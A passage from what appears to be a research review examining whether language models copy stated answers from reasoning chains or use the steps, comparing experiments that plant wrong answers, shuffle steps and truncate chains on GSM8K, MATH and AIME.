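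The 9.5% is hard to reconcile with Garcia's results, where the same Qwen model followed the planted line 59% or 100% of the time. Garcia replaced the sentence stating the right answer, while Liu left the right answer in place and added a wrong one after it. The prompts and the source of the chains also differ. No one has tested which of these differences accounts for the gap, but it is clearly too large to treat a single followed-wrong rate as a fixed property of a model.

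### False answers in AIME chains

Chen and colleagues inserted the false sentence "Thus answer: 123." into GPT-OSS-120B's own chains for AIME 2025, once, twice or three times for every occurrence of the true answer. Three insertions per occurrence would add 21 of these sentences to the chain for the number-bases problem, whose true answer is 70. The table shows accuracy in forced-answer mode.

| Chain | No false answers (%) | Equal number (%) | Twice as many (%) | Three times as many (%) |
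|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otherwise intact | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.3 |
| Lines shuffled | 90.9 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 86.3 |
| Letters removed | 90.0 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.0 |
| Letters removed, lines shuffled | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

A model that copied the most frequent answer would have switched to 123. GPT-OSS almost never missed a problem it would otherwise have got right, at least while the lines were in order, which rules out this simple kind of copying.

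Chen and colleagues go further and suggest that the calculations in the chain form a coherent structure that points to the correct answer and suppresses false ones. That could be true, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the true answer stays in the chain. GPT-OSS could ignore the false answer, 123, and still copy the true one, 70. Masking the true answer had lowered its score by 18 points, so it does seem to use the written answer when it can.

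The planted number was also easy to dismiss. It was 123 for all 30 problems, and nothing in the working led to it. Chen and colleagues don't report where they put the false sentences. If the chain's own conclusion still came last, a model that copied the last stated answer would have scored just as well. The small decline with shuffled lines fits this explanation, since shuffling could move a false sentence to the end. However, a model that relied only on the last line should have lost much more than 5 points if a large share of the lines were false.

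They also give accuracy without a followed-wrong rate, so it isn't clear that the model answered 123 on the problems it newly got wrong. One row looks odd because accuracy was exactly 83.3% four times with the letters removed and the lines shuffled, although the model sampled its answers with some randomness. This may be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking that the false sentences were in the model's input in that condition.

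### When the model can keep reasoning

Models may recover from a wrong number more easily if they can write more before they answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the start of a GSM8K solution containing one wrong calculation and had them complete the solution and answer. In one example, a player joins 9 groups of 4 other people, and the chain gives 9 × 4 as 15.

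The error cut accuracy by 50–60% in small models, and the loss shrank steeply as models got larger. A model that uses the 15 and subtracts 3 repeated players will output 12, which appears nowhere in the supplied text. The model has then both copied the 15 and calculated with it, so this kind of error tests something different from a planted final answer.

Aravindan and Kejriwal also tried leaving the correct calculation in place and adding that the problem's author believed a different, wrong one. This had a much smaller effect, a loss of about 10% in small models. Some of the false equations were absurd, such as 3/4 × 4000 = −8528, so models may have rejected them. Having the right number nearby may also have helped, as in Gemma's case.

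In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model can reach a wrong conclusion in its thinking span and still give the right final answer. They placed an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the span and let the model continue. In one case, the error led a 32-billion-parameter model to conclude in its thinking that the answer was $20, but it still gave the correct final answer of $18.

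Three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, ended their thinking with a wrong answer but then answered correctly in 55–78% of GSM8K trials and 41–59% of MATH-500 trials. They openly corrected the error in less than 6% of GSM8K trials. Qwen3-4B more often identified the mistake while thinking, and silently recovered from it in 20.1% of GSM8K trials and 10.8% of MATH-500 trials.

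A model that always copied the conclusion of its chain couldn't do this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a similar model, followed Garcia's planted answer 98% of the time. The results most likely differ because Phan and colleagues let the model write a full answer after the thinking span, so it could lay out the solution again without the error.

Phan and colleagues argue that the model detected the mistake without mentioning it, rather than ignoring the chain. To test this, they hid the question in one version and made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. Recoveries continued in both versions. This makes it less likely that the model solved the problem from scratch, but it could still have reworked the steps using information about the problem in the chain. Forced-answer mode would be a more direct test.

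Recovery was much rarer when the errors were the model's own. On GSM8K without a planted error, the 8B model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of cases and corrected only about one in nine of them. It didn't necessarily copy the uncorrected conclusions into its answers, since a model that misinterpreted the problem once would probably do so again.

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had earlier measured robustness to subtler changes. They changed digits in the final results of DeepSeek-R1's chains and showed the chains to five reasoning models as the models' "previous thought". The score is d / (2d − c), where d is the number of altered digits and c is the number the model repeated. It runs from 0.5 for complete resistance to 1 for complete adoption, except in a few cases of wider confusion, which score 2.

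When one digit was changed in the reasoning chains for six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all scored 1.00, o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. DeepSeek-R1 stopped without answering on three of the six, so its score appears to be based on only the other three. Models noticed larger changes more often. The scores measure how well models from early 2025 resisted tampering. They don't isolate readout, because the altered chains were part of the prompt and the models could reason again.

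### What could reconcile the results

The tests that limited new reasoning differ in several ways at once.

| Test | Model | Right answer still in the chain? | Place of the wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia, line replaced | Qwen 2.5-7B | Usually, in the last step | End | Followed 59–100% |
| Liu, every answer replaced | Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | Everywhere the answer was | Followed 92% |
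| Liu, line added | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | End | Followed 88–95% |
| Liu, line added | Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | End | Followed 9.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Yes, often several times | Not reported | Accuracy unchanged |

Comparisons within model families support size as a partial explanation. GPT-OSS is nearly four times the size of the Qwen model that followed Garcia's planted line only once in 100 trials. But size can't explain why results for the same 7B model range from 9.5% to 100%.

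Position could explain part of the difference. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the chain to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B's followed-wrong rate dropped from 59% to 2%. If Chen and colleagues scattered their false sentences through the chain, most were in places where even a much smaller model might have ignored them.

Repetition of the right answer may also matter, though not simply by the number of times it appears. A long AIME chain contains several consistent statements of the right answer, while a GSM8K solution may contain only one after its closing line is removed. GPT-OSS might therefore resist the wrong answer because it is large, or because its chains make the right answer unusually easy to find.

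A better experiment would give the same AIME chains to several sizes of one model family and plant a different, plausible wrong answer for each problem. It would vary the position of the wrong answer separately from the number of right answers left in the chain. Each model would get only enough tokens to state a number, and the researcher would record whether that number was the right answer, the planted one or something else.

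If position determines which answer GPT-OSS follows, it should start following the wrong one when that comes last. If repetition of the right answer prevents this, GPT-OSS should follow the wrong answer more often as the researcher removes copies of the right one. If the model's size is enough to prevent it, GPT-OSS should still answer correctly with the wrong answer last and only one right answer left, while a small model given the same chain should follow the wrong answer. The most informative condition would replace every right answer, as Liu did. Copying could then only produce the wrong answer, so a correct reply would be good evidence that the model had calculated the answer or worked it out from the remaining steps.

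### Copying, obeying or completing a format

A high followed-wrong rate shows that the reply came from the planted text, but not why the model used it. It could be copying the most recent answer it finds. It could be accepting a stated conclusion, which Garcia suggests models might learn to do from training to follow instructions. Or it could be completing a familiar format, in which the number after "The answer is" is repeated in the final answer.

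Liu's models copied a number far more often when the text presented it as the answer than when it stood alone or followed "Note:". This doesn't fit well with the idea that models simply copy the latest number, whatever it is.

A habit tied to one answer format doesn't explain the copying well either. Liu replaced the "####" before the final answer with markers the models were unlikely to have seen, such as "##FINAL##", and they still copied the wrong number at least 90% of the time. They also followed "actually it should be", which isn't the standard closing sentence. The models may still have a broader habit of repeating the answer stated in the conclusion, because almost any worked solution gives that same answer as the final one.

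Base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, help test whether obedience explains the effect. Garcia ran the standard conflict test on the base version of Qwen 2.5-7B, and it followed the wrong answer 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the instruction-trained version. The effect therefore doesn't require training to follow instructions.

It is less certain whether instruction training makes models less likely to follow a planted answer. The instruction-trained 7B model followed every planted answer when Garcia used the stronger ending, so any protection was fragile. Liu's results for the smaller Qwen weakly suggest that instruction training increases copying. The base version copied an added wrong answer 71.5% of the time, compared with 88–95% after instruction training. But the base version got only 75.5% right with an intact chain, so much of that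 gap may reflect trouble with the task. The base version of Llama copied the wrong answer 5.5% of the time before Liu added four worked examples, and 89% afterward. The examples also included solutions whose final answer repeated the one in the text, which may have encouraged the copying.

These results favour the explanation that models learn this behaviour from ordinary text, where a solution's stated conclusion is nearly always its answer. The behaviour could still involve a kind of deference, since a base model may have learned that conclusions are reliable without being trained to obey.

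It's also debatable whether following the line is a mistake. After a solution that ends "The answer is 31", a request for the final answer could mean "solve the problem" or "report what this solution concluded", and 31 is correct for the second task. Stating the task explicitly would help distinguish a model that is reporting the solution's conclusion from one that can't use the steps.

Changing what the planted line asserts would further distinguish the explanations. If the chain ended "The answer is not 31", a model that copied the number in the answer sentence would still answer 31, while one that treated the statement as true would avoid it. A line such as "A student who often makes mistakes says the answer is 31" would keep the number in the same place but attribute it to an unreliable source. None of these experiments included either version.

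## Moving the answer and reordering the steps

Models mostly copy a planted number when it comes at the end of a chain, in a sentence that presents it as the answer. In an ordinary solution, that sentence also follows a series of steps in logical order. To tell whether position, wording or order makes the answer usable, a researcher has to change one and keep the others fixed. The table shows these changes for the pencil problem.

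| What changes | Chain the model receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = 27. The answer is 27. |
| Order of the steps | 36 − 9 = 27. 3 × 12 = 36. The answer is 27. |
| Position of the answer line | The answer is 27. 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = 27. |
| Order and position | 36 − 9 = 27. The answer is 27. 3 × 12 = 36. |
| Wording | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = 27. Note: 27. |

Moving the answer line to the front is a weak test here because the last step still ends in 27, so a model that just copies the last number would still be right. If the order of the steps also changes, the same model would answer 36.

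### The position of the answer

Liu divided GSM8K reasoning chains into steps and treated the last step containing the correct answer as the answer step. Shuffling all the steps lowered accuracy. Keeping the answer step at the end and shuffling only the others recovered 99% of that loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 93% for Llama-3.2-1B, so the order of the earlier steps hardly affected accuracy.

For problems with at least five steps, Liu also put the answer step at five different places and shuffled the rest around it.

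| Place of the answer step | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 61.4 | 66.7 |
| One quarter of the way | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| Halfway | 64.9 | 66.7 |
| Three quarters of the way | 68.5 | 76.7 |
| End | 99.2 | 96.3 |

As the answer is moved later in the chain, accuracy changes slowly at first, then jumps by 31 points for Qwen and 20 for Llama when the answer reaches the last position. A general preference for recent text should produce a steadier rise, so Liu concludes that these models read the answer from the end of the chain.

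But the models also got 61–67% right with the answer step at the front, compared with about 10% when every number in the chain was wrong, so they could often find the answer far from the end. In some of these chains, a step that originally came earlier probably contained the answer too, as "36 − 9 = 27" does in the pencil problem, and shuffling could have put that step last.

Qwen's jump may have another cause. Qwen tends to write numbered lists, and when Liu shuffled the steps of chains it had written, 79.6% of its errors came from continuing the list instead of answering. If the main experiments also used Qwen's own chains, as seems likely, much of the accuracy loss came from the same problem. Ending the chain with the answer step would prevent these errors, whether or not Qwen copies from the last position. Llama's smaller jump is better evidence of such copying, since Liu reports the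 list problem only for Qwen.

Gemma's curve was flat, but Gemma had failed the check with an unedited chain. On 196 problems where it passed that check, keeping the answer step at the end recovered 71% of the loss caused by shuffling the steps.

Position also mattered when Garcia moved a wrong answer into a header labelled "Context:", which cut Qwen 2.5-7B's followed-wrong rate from 0.59 to 0.02. The model got 94% right with the wrong answer in the header and 93% with the right one there, so it evidently used the steps and ignored the header. However, the test changed more than position, because an answer labelled as context is no longer presented as the solution's conclusion.

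These scores also count against Garcia's explanation for why Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy fell sharply when a neutral sentence replaced the answer line. Garcia attributes the drop to the loss of the answer, citing the 93%, but the model did just as well when the header was wrong and no line stated the right answer. This fits better with the view that the neutral sentence caused sign errors.

In another test, Garcia put the answer statement at the start, middle or end of 500 GSM8K chains. When the statement was wrong, the model followed it 5%, 1% and 39% of the time, respectively. When it was correct, accuracy was 15%, 53% and 94%. The low rate at the start is weak evidence that the model resisted the wrong answer, because accuracy was also low when the statement there was correct. Something about this placement seems to have disrupted the model's reading of the whole chain, which didn't happen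 with the header.

### The wording around the answer

Whether a model copies a number depends on how the number is worded as well as where it appears. In Liu's wording test, Qwen2.5-1.5B copied a wrong number placed last in the chain 89% of the time when it was stated as the answer, 45% when it appeared without any wording, and 21% when it was presented as a note. When the model didn't copy the bare number or the note, it nearly always gave the right answer, which was still in the chain.

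The exact form of the number matters much less. Liu replaced the numbers in 335 chains with English words, and accuracy fell by only 2.4 points. Most of the errors came where the final answer itself was spelled out. A model that turns "twenty-seven" into 27 may still be taking its answer from the text without doing the calculation, even though it isn't repeating a token.

### Shuffling steps, words and tokens

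Liu measured how much of a chain's benefit survives shuffling with this formula:

benefit kept = (shuffled accuracy − no-chain accuracy) / (ordered accuracy − no-chain accuracy)

Shuffling the steps kept 68–87% of the accuracy gained from ordered chains across the three small models. For Qwen, which scored 100% with ordered chains and about 11% with none, keeping 68% of the gain means an accuracy of roughly 72%. Shuffling all the tokens removed the whole gain. On GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with new numbers, shuffling the steps kept 73% of the gain for Qwen and 81% for Llama, so memorised solutions don't explain the result.

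Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on AIME 2025 with much larger models in forced-answer mode. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Chain | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.00 | 91.33 | 88.67 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.00 | 90.94 | 89.67 |
| Words shuffled within each line | 72.00 | 90.60 | 90.33 |
| All words shuffled | 77.67 | 62.21 | 89.67 |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.33 | 3.33 | 16.33 |
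| Words replaced at random | 0.00 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

Shuffling the lines had almost no effect. Two of the models did as well as usual even when all the words in the chain were shuffled. Only GPT-OSS did much worse, and it still got 62% right. The version of OLMo without instruction training scored 78.67% with shuffled lines and 78.33% with shuffled words, so this tolerance doesn't depend on instruction training.

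A shuffled chain still contains the answer, often many times. The answer may also still be labelled, since "\boxed{70}" has no spaces and shuffling words would leave it intact. GPT-OSS might lose more accuracy because its chains label the answer differently; the GPT-OSS chain that Chen and colleagues publish has no box. Shuffling tokens can break up such labels and run numbers together, so that a 70 next to a 56 becomes 7056.

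GPT-OSS doesn't seem to identify the answer by frequency alone, even when the chain's words are shuffled. It scored 64.9% on shuffled chains with three false answers for every true one, slightly more than without the false answers. But when all letters were also removed from the chains, adding the false answers lowered accuracy from 37.3% to 30.3%, so frequency may matter more when there are fewer other clues.

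Shuffling lines lowered programming scores by 9.6 points for OLMo, 6.9 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek, although Chen and colleagues state that it lowers scores by less than half a point in all the areas they tested. A model needs far more from the chain to write a program than to give one number, and the order of a program's lines affects what it does.

### How much local order is enough?

Wang and Wei tested sizes between single words and whole sentences. They cut each chain into blocks of n words and shuffled the blocks while keeping the words inside each block in order. With blocks of two, the pencil chain might become "is 27. 12 = The answer − 9 3 × = 27. 36. 36". They then calculated how much of the gap between shuffled words and shuffled sentences each block size recovered:

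recovery = (block accuracy − word-shuffle accuracy) / (sentence-shuffle accuracy − word-shuffle accuracy)

On MATH-Hard, a difficult selection from MATH, one pairing of writer and reader gave these results.

| Chain | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Single words shuffled | 33.3 |
| Two-word blocks shuffled | 47.3 |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 57.8 |
| Five-word blocks shuffled | 64.3 |
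| Sentences shuffled | 68.8 |
| Intact | 70.7 |

Three-word blocks recovered 69% of the gap ((57.8 − 33.3) / (68.8 − 33.3)). Four of the eight pairings recovered at least half with three-word blocks, and the other four needed five-word blocks to do so. Shuffling whole sentences made little difference, ranging from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 4.1.

Wang and Wei conclude that a finished chain helps mainly through its words and the short phrases they form. Word order does matter to models in general, because they needed much longer intact blocks when the question was shuffled instead of the chain. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the chain must supply something more specific than related vocabulary.

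These results don't show what the short phrases contribute in mathematics. A three-word block can hold "answer is 27", which labels the answer, or "9 = 27", which is part of a calculation. Wang and Wei removed answers only from multiple-choice chains, so the MATH-Hard chains presumably still contained them. Repeating the block test with every answer token masked would help show whether the phrases matter because they label the answer or because they keep parts of a calculation together.

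### Tasks without arithmetic

Liu predicted that shuffling would lower small models' accuracy more when the chain doesn't end in a number they can copy. This was tested on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In one, the model works out the order of several objects from clues, and in the other, it tracks who holds what after a series of swaps. Both have three options, so guessing scores about 33%.

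| Task | Model | Ordered (%) | Shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.5 | 39.5 |
| Logical deduction | Llama-3.2-1B | 43.1 | 9.2 |
| Tracking objects | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88.7 | 58.5 |
| Tracking objects | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.9 | 35.9 |

Liu reports that the models kept 44% and 21% of their ordered accuracy on logical deduction after shuffling, whereas the 68–87% for GSM8K was calculated after subtracting a baseline. Subtracting the guessing rate makes the figures more comparable. Qwen then keeps only 11% on logical deduction and 46% on tracking objects, while Llama keeps 7% on tracking objects and falls below the guessing rate on logical deduction. The drop from shuffling is therefore larger than the published comparison suggests, although Llama's scores with ordered chains were too low to make it a good test.

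It's less clear that the missing number caused the drop. When a chain tracks a series of swaps, the answer is the arrangement that comes last. Shuffling the steps makes an earlier arrangement look final, which would mislead a careful reader as well as a model that copies.

The larger models don't fit Liu's prediction either. On the multiple-choice science questions that Chen and colleagues used, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek lost nothing when the lines were out of order, and OLMo lost 2.5 points. Wang and Wei also found that shuffling sentences had little effect in multiple-choice chains, including those for logic questions. Models can evidently tolerate shuffling even when the chain doesn't end in a number.

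### Why tolerance of shuffling doesn't show copying

A model doesn't need the steps in order, whether it copies 27 from an answer line or uses the steps to calculate it. Someone who reads "36 − 9 = 27" before "3 × 12 = 36" can see where the 36 came from and restore the order. Many solutions also contain calculations that don't depend on each other, so more than one order is logical.

Hiding the answer and then shuffling the lines is a more direct test. If GPT-OSS tolerates shuffling only because it can copy the answer, order should matter once the answer is hidden. Chen and colleagues' AIME results can be used to check this.

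| What is missing | Lines in order (%) | Lines shuffled (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 90.9 | 0.4 |
| Answer | 73.3 | 71.3 | 2.0 |
| Letters | 96.0 | 90.6 | 5.4 |
| Answer and letters | 68.1 | 51.8 | 16.3 |
| Question and letters | 92.8 | 54.0 | 38.8 |

With the answer masked, shuffling the lines still lowered the score by only 2 points. GPT-OSS could therefore work out many answers it couldn't copy, even with the lines in the wrong order. But shuffling leaves the text within each line intact, including "21+49 = ■", so some of these problems needed only one addition.

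In the last row, the answer was visible, but shuffling the lines lowered the score by almost 39 points because GPT-OSS had neither the question nor any words to indicate which number was the answer. When the lines were in order, a number's position apparently helped the model choose. Order can therefore matter to a model that is only looking for the answer and be unimportant to one that calculates.

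These results apply to a model reading a finished chain. A model writing its own chain needs to reach 36 before it can subtract 9. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) uses this difference by putting each conclusion before its working. People can still follow the solution, but the new order should make it harder for another model to learn to reason by imitating it.

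### What happens when a test corrupts one part of the chain

Researchers often look for the steps that matter by corrupting one part of a reasoning chain at a time. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) shifts the numbers in a single step by up to 3 and attributes any change in the model's confidence to that step. In the pencil problem, this could turn "36 − 9 = 27" into "37 − 11 = 25". This edit both corrupts the calculation and inserts a wrong answer, so either could change the model's confidence.

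Garcia used a program to corrupt the first, middle or last third of each chain. It swapped operations, such as plus for minus, and raised numbers by one, so "The answer is 27" in the last third would become "The answer is 28". The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and chains | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, GSM8K, with answer line | 97.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 21.0 |
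| Qwen 2.5-3B, GSM8K, without it | 96.0 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B, GSM8K, with answer line | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B, GSM8K, without it | 90.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH, with boxed answer | 69.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH, without it | 54.0 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 51.0 |
| Phi-3-mini, synthetic chains with no answer line | 80.0 | 3.3 | 71.7 | 70.0 |

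When the reasoning text includes the answer line, corrupting the last third lowers Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. Without the line, the same corruption lowers accuracy by 4 points, and corrupting the middle third has a slightly larger effect. Most of the 76-point drop evidently came from changing the stated answer rather than from corrupting the last reasoning steps.

Garcia describes this as a 19-fold reduction on 300 matched problems. But the 76-point loss comes from 100 problems, and only the 4-point loss comes from 300. The ratio is also very imprecise because it divides by a small number. The confidence interval for the smaller loss runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 95 even if the 76 is exact. The difference of about 72 points is a more useful summary, and it's much too large to be chance.

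It's less certain that the last calculations were unimportant. The shortest solutions had four steps, so the last third could be little more than the answer line. Once a sentence without numbers replaced that line, there may have been almost nothing left to corrupt. This would explain how a 3-billion-parameter model still scored 92%. When Liu replaced every correct answer in the chain with a wrong one, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scored only 7.6%. Counting how many of Garcia's corrupted chains still contained the right answer would settle the question.

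The MATH replication shows the same pattern. Corrupting the last third lowers accuracy by 63 points with the boxed answer and by 3 without it. Garcia calls this a 10.9-fold recovery, based on the share of accuracy that survives corruption, which is 8.7% with the box and 94.4% without it. That figure isn't comparable with the 19 for GSM8K, which is a ratio of losses. The same ratio for MATH would be 21. Without the box, corrupting the middle third lowers accuracy by 15 points, so the model did use some of the earlier working.

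Qwen3-8B is an exception. Corrupting any third of its reasoning had no effect across 100 problems when the answer line was present, but corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 2.7 points when the line was absent. Garcia counts this small loss as support for the general finding, but the answer-placement explanation predicts a larger loss with the line than without it. The result is also puzzling because this model usually followed a planted answer line in other tests.

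### Chains that never state the answer

The 60 synthetic chains assign the question's quantities to named variables in the first steps, calculate with them in the middle, and never restate the final answer at the end. Corrupting the first third lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80.0% to 3.3%. That is well below the 23.3% the model got from the question alone, so the wrong quantities misled it.

The reversal between these chains and GSM8K shows that no one third of a chain is always the most important. Garcia concludes from it that the most sensitive position is always where the answer appears, but the first third of a synthetic chain contains the inputs to the calculation, not its answer. If changing those inputs ruins the result, the model was probably calculating from them. These chains are therefore some of the better evidence that a model uses the steps when there is no answer to copy.

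### The Lanham-style rerun

Garcia also presents the Qwen 2.5-3B results as a rerun of Lanham and colleagues' GSM8K protocol. The last third of the reasoning appears most important when the answer line is included, but no third stands out when it is removed. This shows well how a study could reach the wrong conclusion, but it uses the same figures as the main experiment, so it adds no new evidence.

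The rerun also doesn't closely replicate the original study, which used no GSM8K problems and let the model rewrite the chain after each inserted mistake. It doesn't overturn the results of Lanham and colleagues, because their main finding was that dependence on the chain varies greatly between tasks, not that the last steps matter most.

The effect of a change's position depends on whether the model can keep writing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) changed reasoning models' own chains at fixed points and found that the models usually recovered, but less well from early changes. In Garcia's finished GSM8K chains, late changes were the harmful ones. Combining results from the two settings could easily make this difference look like a disagreement about which steps matter.

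### A protocol for corruption tests

Garcia proposes three requirements for any study that corrupts part of a chain:

1. Measure question-only accuracy. Continue only if accuracy with the chain is significantly higher in a paired test.
2. Find where the chains state the final answer, and report it. If it's always in the same place, treat that as a possible cause of the results.
3. Corrupt the first, middle and last parts separately, and report all the results, including those that aren't significant.

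If the chains end with an answer line, the researcher should then replace that line with a neutral sentence and repeat the test. If a different part of the chain is now most sensitive to corruption, the original result reflected where the answer appeared. Garcia considers this check most important for models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, since Qwen 2.5-32B lost at most 2 points when any third of a chain without an answer line was corrupted.

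The protocol also needs to test the neutral sentence on chains that still have their answer line. Removing that line leaves the answer in the last calculation, so the protocol needs to count how many times the correct answer still appears in each corrupted chain. Recording the wrong replies as well as the accuracy would show whether a model given "The answer is 28" answers 28 or fails in some other way.

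## Stopping the chain before the answer appears

Corrupting or shuffling a finished chain shows how a model uses it as input. To test whether writing the chain helps the model reach its answer, researchers stop the model after each step and prompt it for an answer. They can then compare accuracy before and after the answer first appears in the chain. In the pencil problem, 27 first appears in the second step.

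| Stop after | What the model has written | What a reply of 27 would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (Only the question) | It recalled, guessed or silently calculated the answer |
| First step | 3 × 12 = 36. | It did the last subtraction silently |
| Second step | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = 27. | It may have copied 27 |
| Answer line | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = 27. The answer is 27. | It may have copied 27 |

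Suppose the model is wrong at the first two stops and right at the last two. It may well be copying the answer from the chain there, but it most likely worked the number out while writing the second step, since it couldn't give the answer one step earlier. If it had answered 27 at the first stop, it may not have needed the chain.

Plotting average accuracy against step number blurs any change in accuracy when the answer appears, because one chain may reach its answer in step two and another in step six. It's better to count steps before and after the first answer token in each chain. Liu's single cut just before that token gives one point on that curve.

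### Stopping after every step on GSM8K

Garcia let two Qwen models write their own solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, cut each solution off after every step, and immediately asked for the final answer. A second test did the same with solutions known to be correct for 100 problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Chain | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
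| Qwen 2.5-3B's own | 1.5 | 2 | 14 | 27 | 24 | 56 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B's own | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| Known correct | 2 | 5 | 27 | 53 | 77 | 99 |

With no reasoning steps, each Qwen model got three problems right. With one step, each got four right, and with the complete chain, the 3B model got 112 right and the 7B model got 98. After the first step, the models could give only about 4% of the answers they eventually got right. Garcia reports this as under 5%, but with so few cases the confidence intervals extend to 8.8% and 10%.

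This is good evidence against the idea that these models settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It is less informative about the end of the chain. Accuracy more than doubles between the fourth step and the complete chain for both models, an increase that could come from the last calculation or from a closing line that repeats its result. Garcia doesn't mark where each answer first appears, so we can't separate these two effects.

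The 3B model's fall from 27% to 24% may be chance. It could also be that the model gives its latest intermediate result, such as 36 in the pencil problem, when it has to answer partway through a solution. Recording the wrong answers would show which explanation is right.

### Answers the model can't yet state

A model that gives a wrong answer when stopped early might still hold the correct answer internally, in a form it can't yet turn into text. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) looked for such hidden answers.

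Kudo and colleagues used small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model copies out the equations, finds that B = 5, substitutes it to get A = 1 + 5, and finishes with A = 6. Every value is a single digit, and the models solve nearly all the puzzles. The researchers trained linear probes, a kind of simple classifier, to read the value of A or B from the model's internal state at each token. They trained each probe on 10,000 puzzles, tested it on 2,000 others that shared no equations with the training set, and counted a value as readable once accuracy passed 90%.

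Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain, the best probe read the final answer correctly 17.9% of the time, which isn't much better than guessing a digit. Accuracy reached at least 97% only in the last equation of the chain, where the model writes the answer. The pattern was the same in all nine models tested, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters. The best probe's accuracy before the chain ranged from 17.8% to 26.0% across these models.

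Before the chain began, probes correctly identified the intermediate value B, which takes only one addition, 50.5% of the time in the 7B model and 67.4% in the 32B version. A model may therefore do some of the calculation while it reads the question.

To find out whether that early work mattered, Kudo and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on one puzzle, saved its internal states, and inserted some of them into a run on a different puzzle. If the output changed to the first puzzle's answer, the states they had swapped in must have influenced it. Swapping states from the chain often changed the final answer, while swapping states from the question had little effect. Even for B, the copy of "B = 2 + 3" in the chain mattered and the original in the question hardly did, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. Some other model families showed a weak effect from the question. (The success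 rates appear as shading on a heatmap, so it's hard to put a number on how strong the effect is.)

The experiment's setup helps explain why the question had so little influence. The chain starts by copying out every equation the model needs, and Kudo and colleagues kept the chain's text fixed while they swapped the states, so the model needed little from the question. At the last step, it also had only one addition left to do. The swaps mostly affected the output when they were made in the same equation as the output, or in the latest equation that stated a value the output needed. A model that only added 1 and 5 at the end would also produce this pattern.

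Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains faithfully reflect the model's computation. It seems safer to conclude only that the model didn't work out the answer while reading the question and carry it through to the end. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, but the probe and swap results agree, so a hidden answer is unlikely in these puzzles.

Problems that need no working may be different. Kudo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kyle Cox in which a probe could predict answers to sports questions before the chain began, but predicted answers to logical deduction questions poorly.

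### Handing a partial chain to another model

In *Reasoning that Travels*, researchers stopped one model's chain partway and had another model answer. Three stronger models wrote chains for AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, and four weaker models served as receivers. The researchers divided each chain into ten parts of similar length and gave each receiver the first part, then the first two, and so on. They also recorded which part was the first to contain the correct answer as a standalone number.

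Receivers given complete chains almost matched the models that wrote the chains, although they solved only 16–46% of the problems on their own. The point at which they first became correct depended heavily on whether they could continue reasoning.

| Mode | First correct before the answer appeared (%) | First correct at or after that point (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 5.5 | 94.5 |
| Free generation | 88.1 | 11.9 |

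These percentages cover cases where the writer solved the problem and the receiver got it right at least once. They aren't shares of the accuracy gain. In free generation, some early successes may be on problems the receiver could have solved without help.

A separate analysis comes closer to measuring the gain. In 494 of 1,080 combinations of 90 problems and 12 model pairs (about 46%), the receiver failed without a chain but succeeded in free generation when given a partial chain that did not yet contain the answer. A language model labelled about half of these partial chains as mainly supplying an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem into cases, and the other half as supplying intermediate results. Much of the help in free generation therefore comes before there is an answer to copy, while very little does in forced-answer mode.

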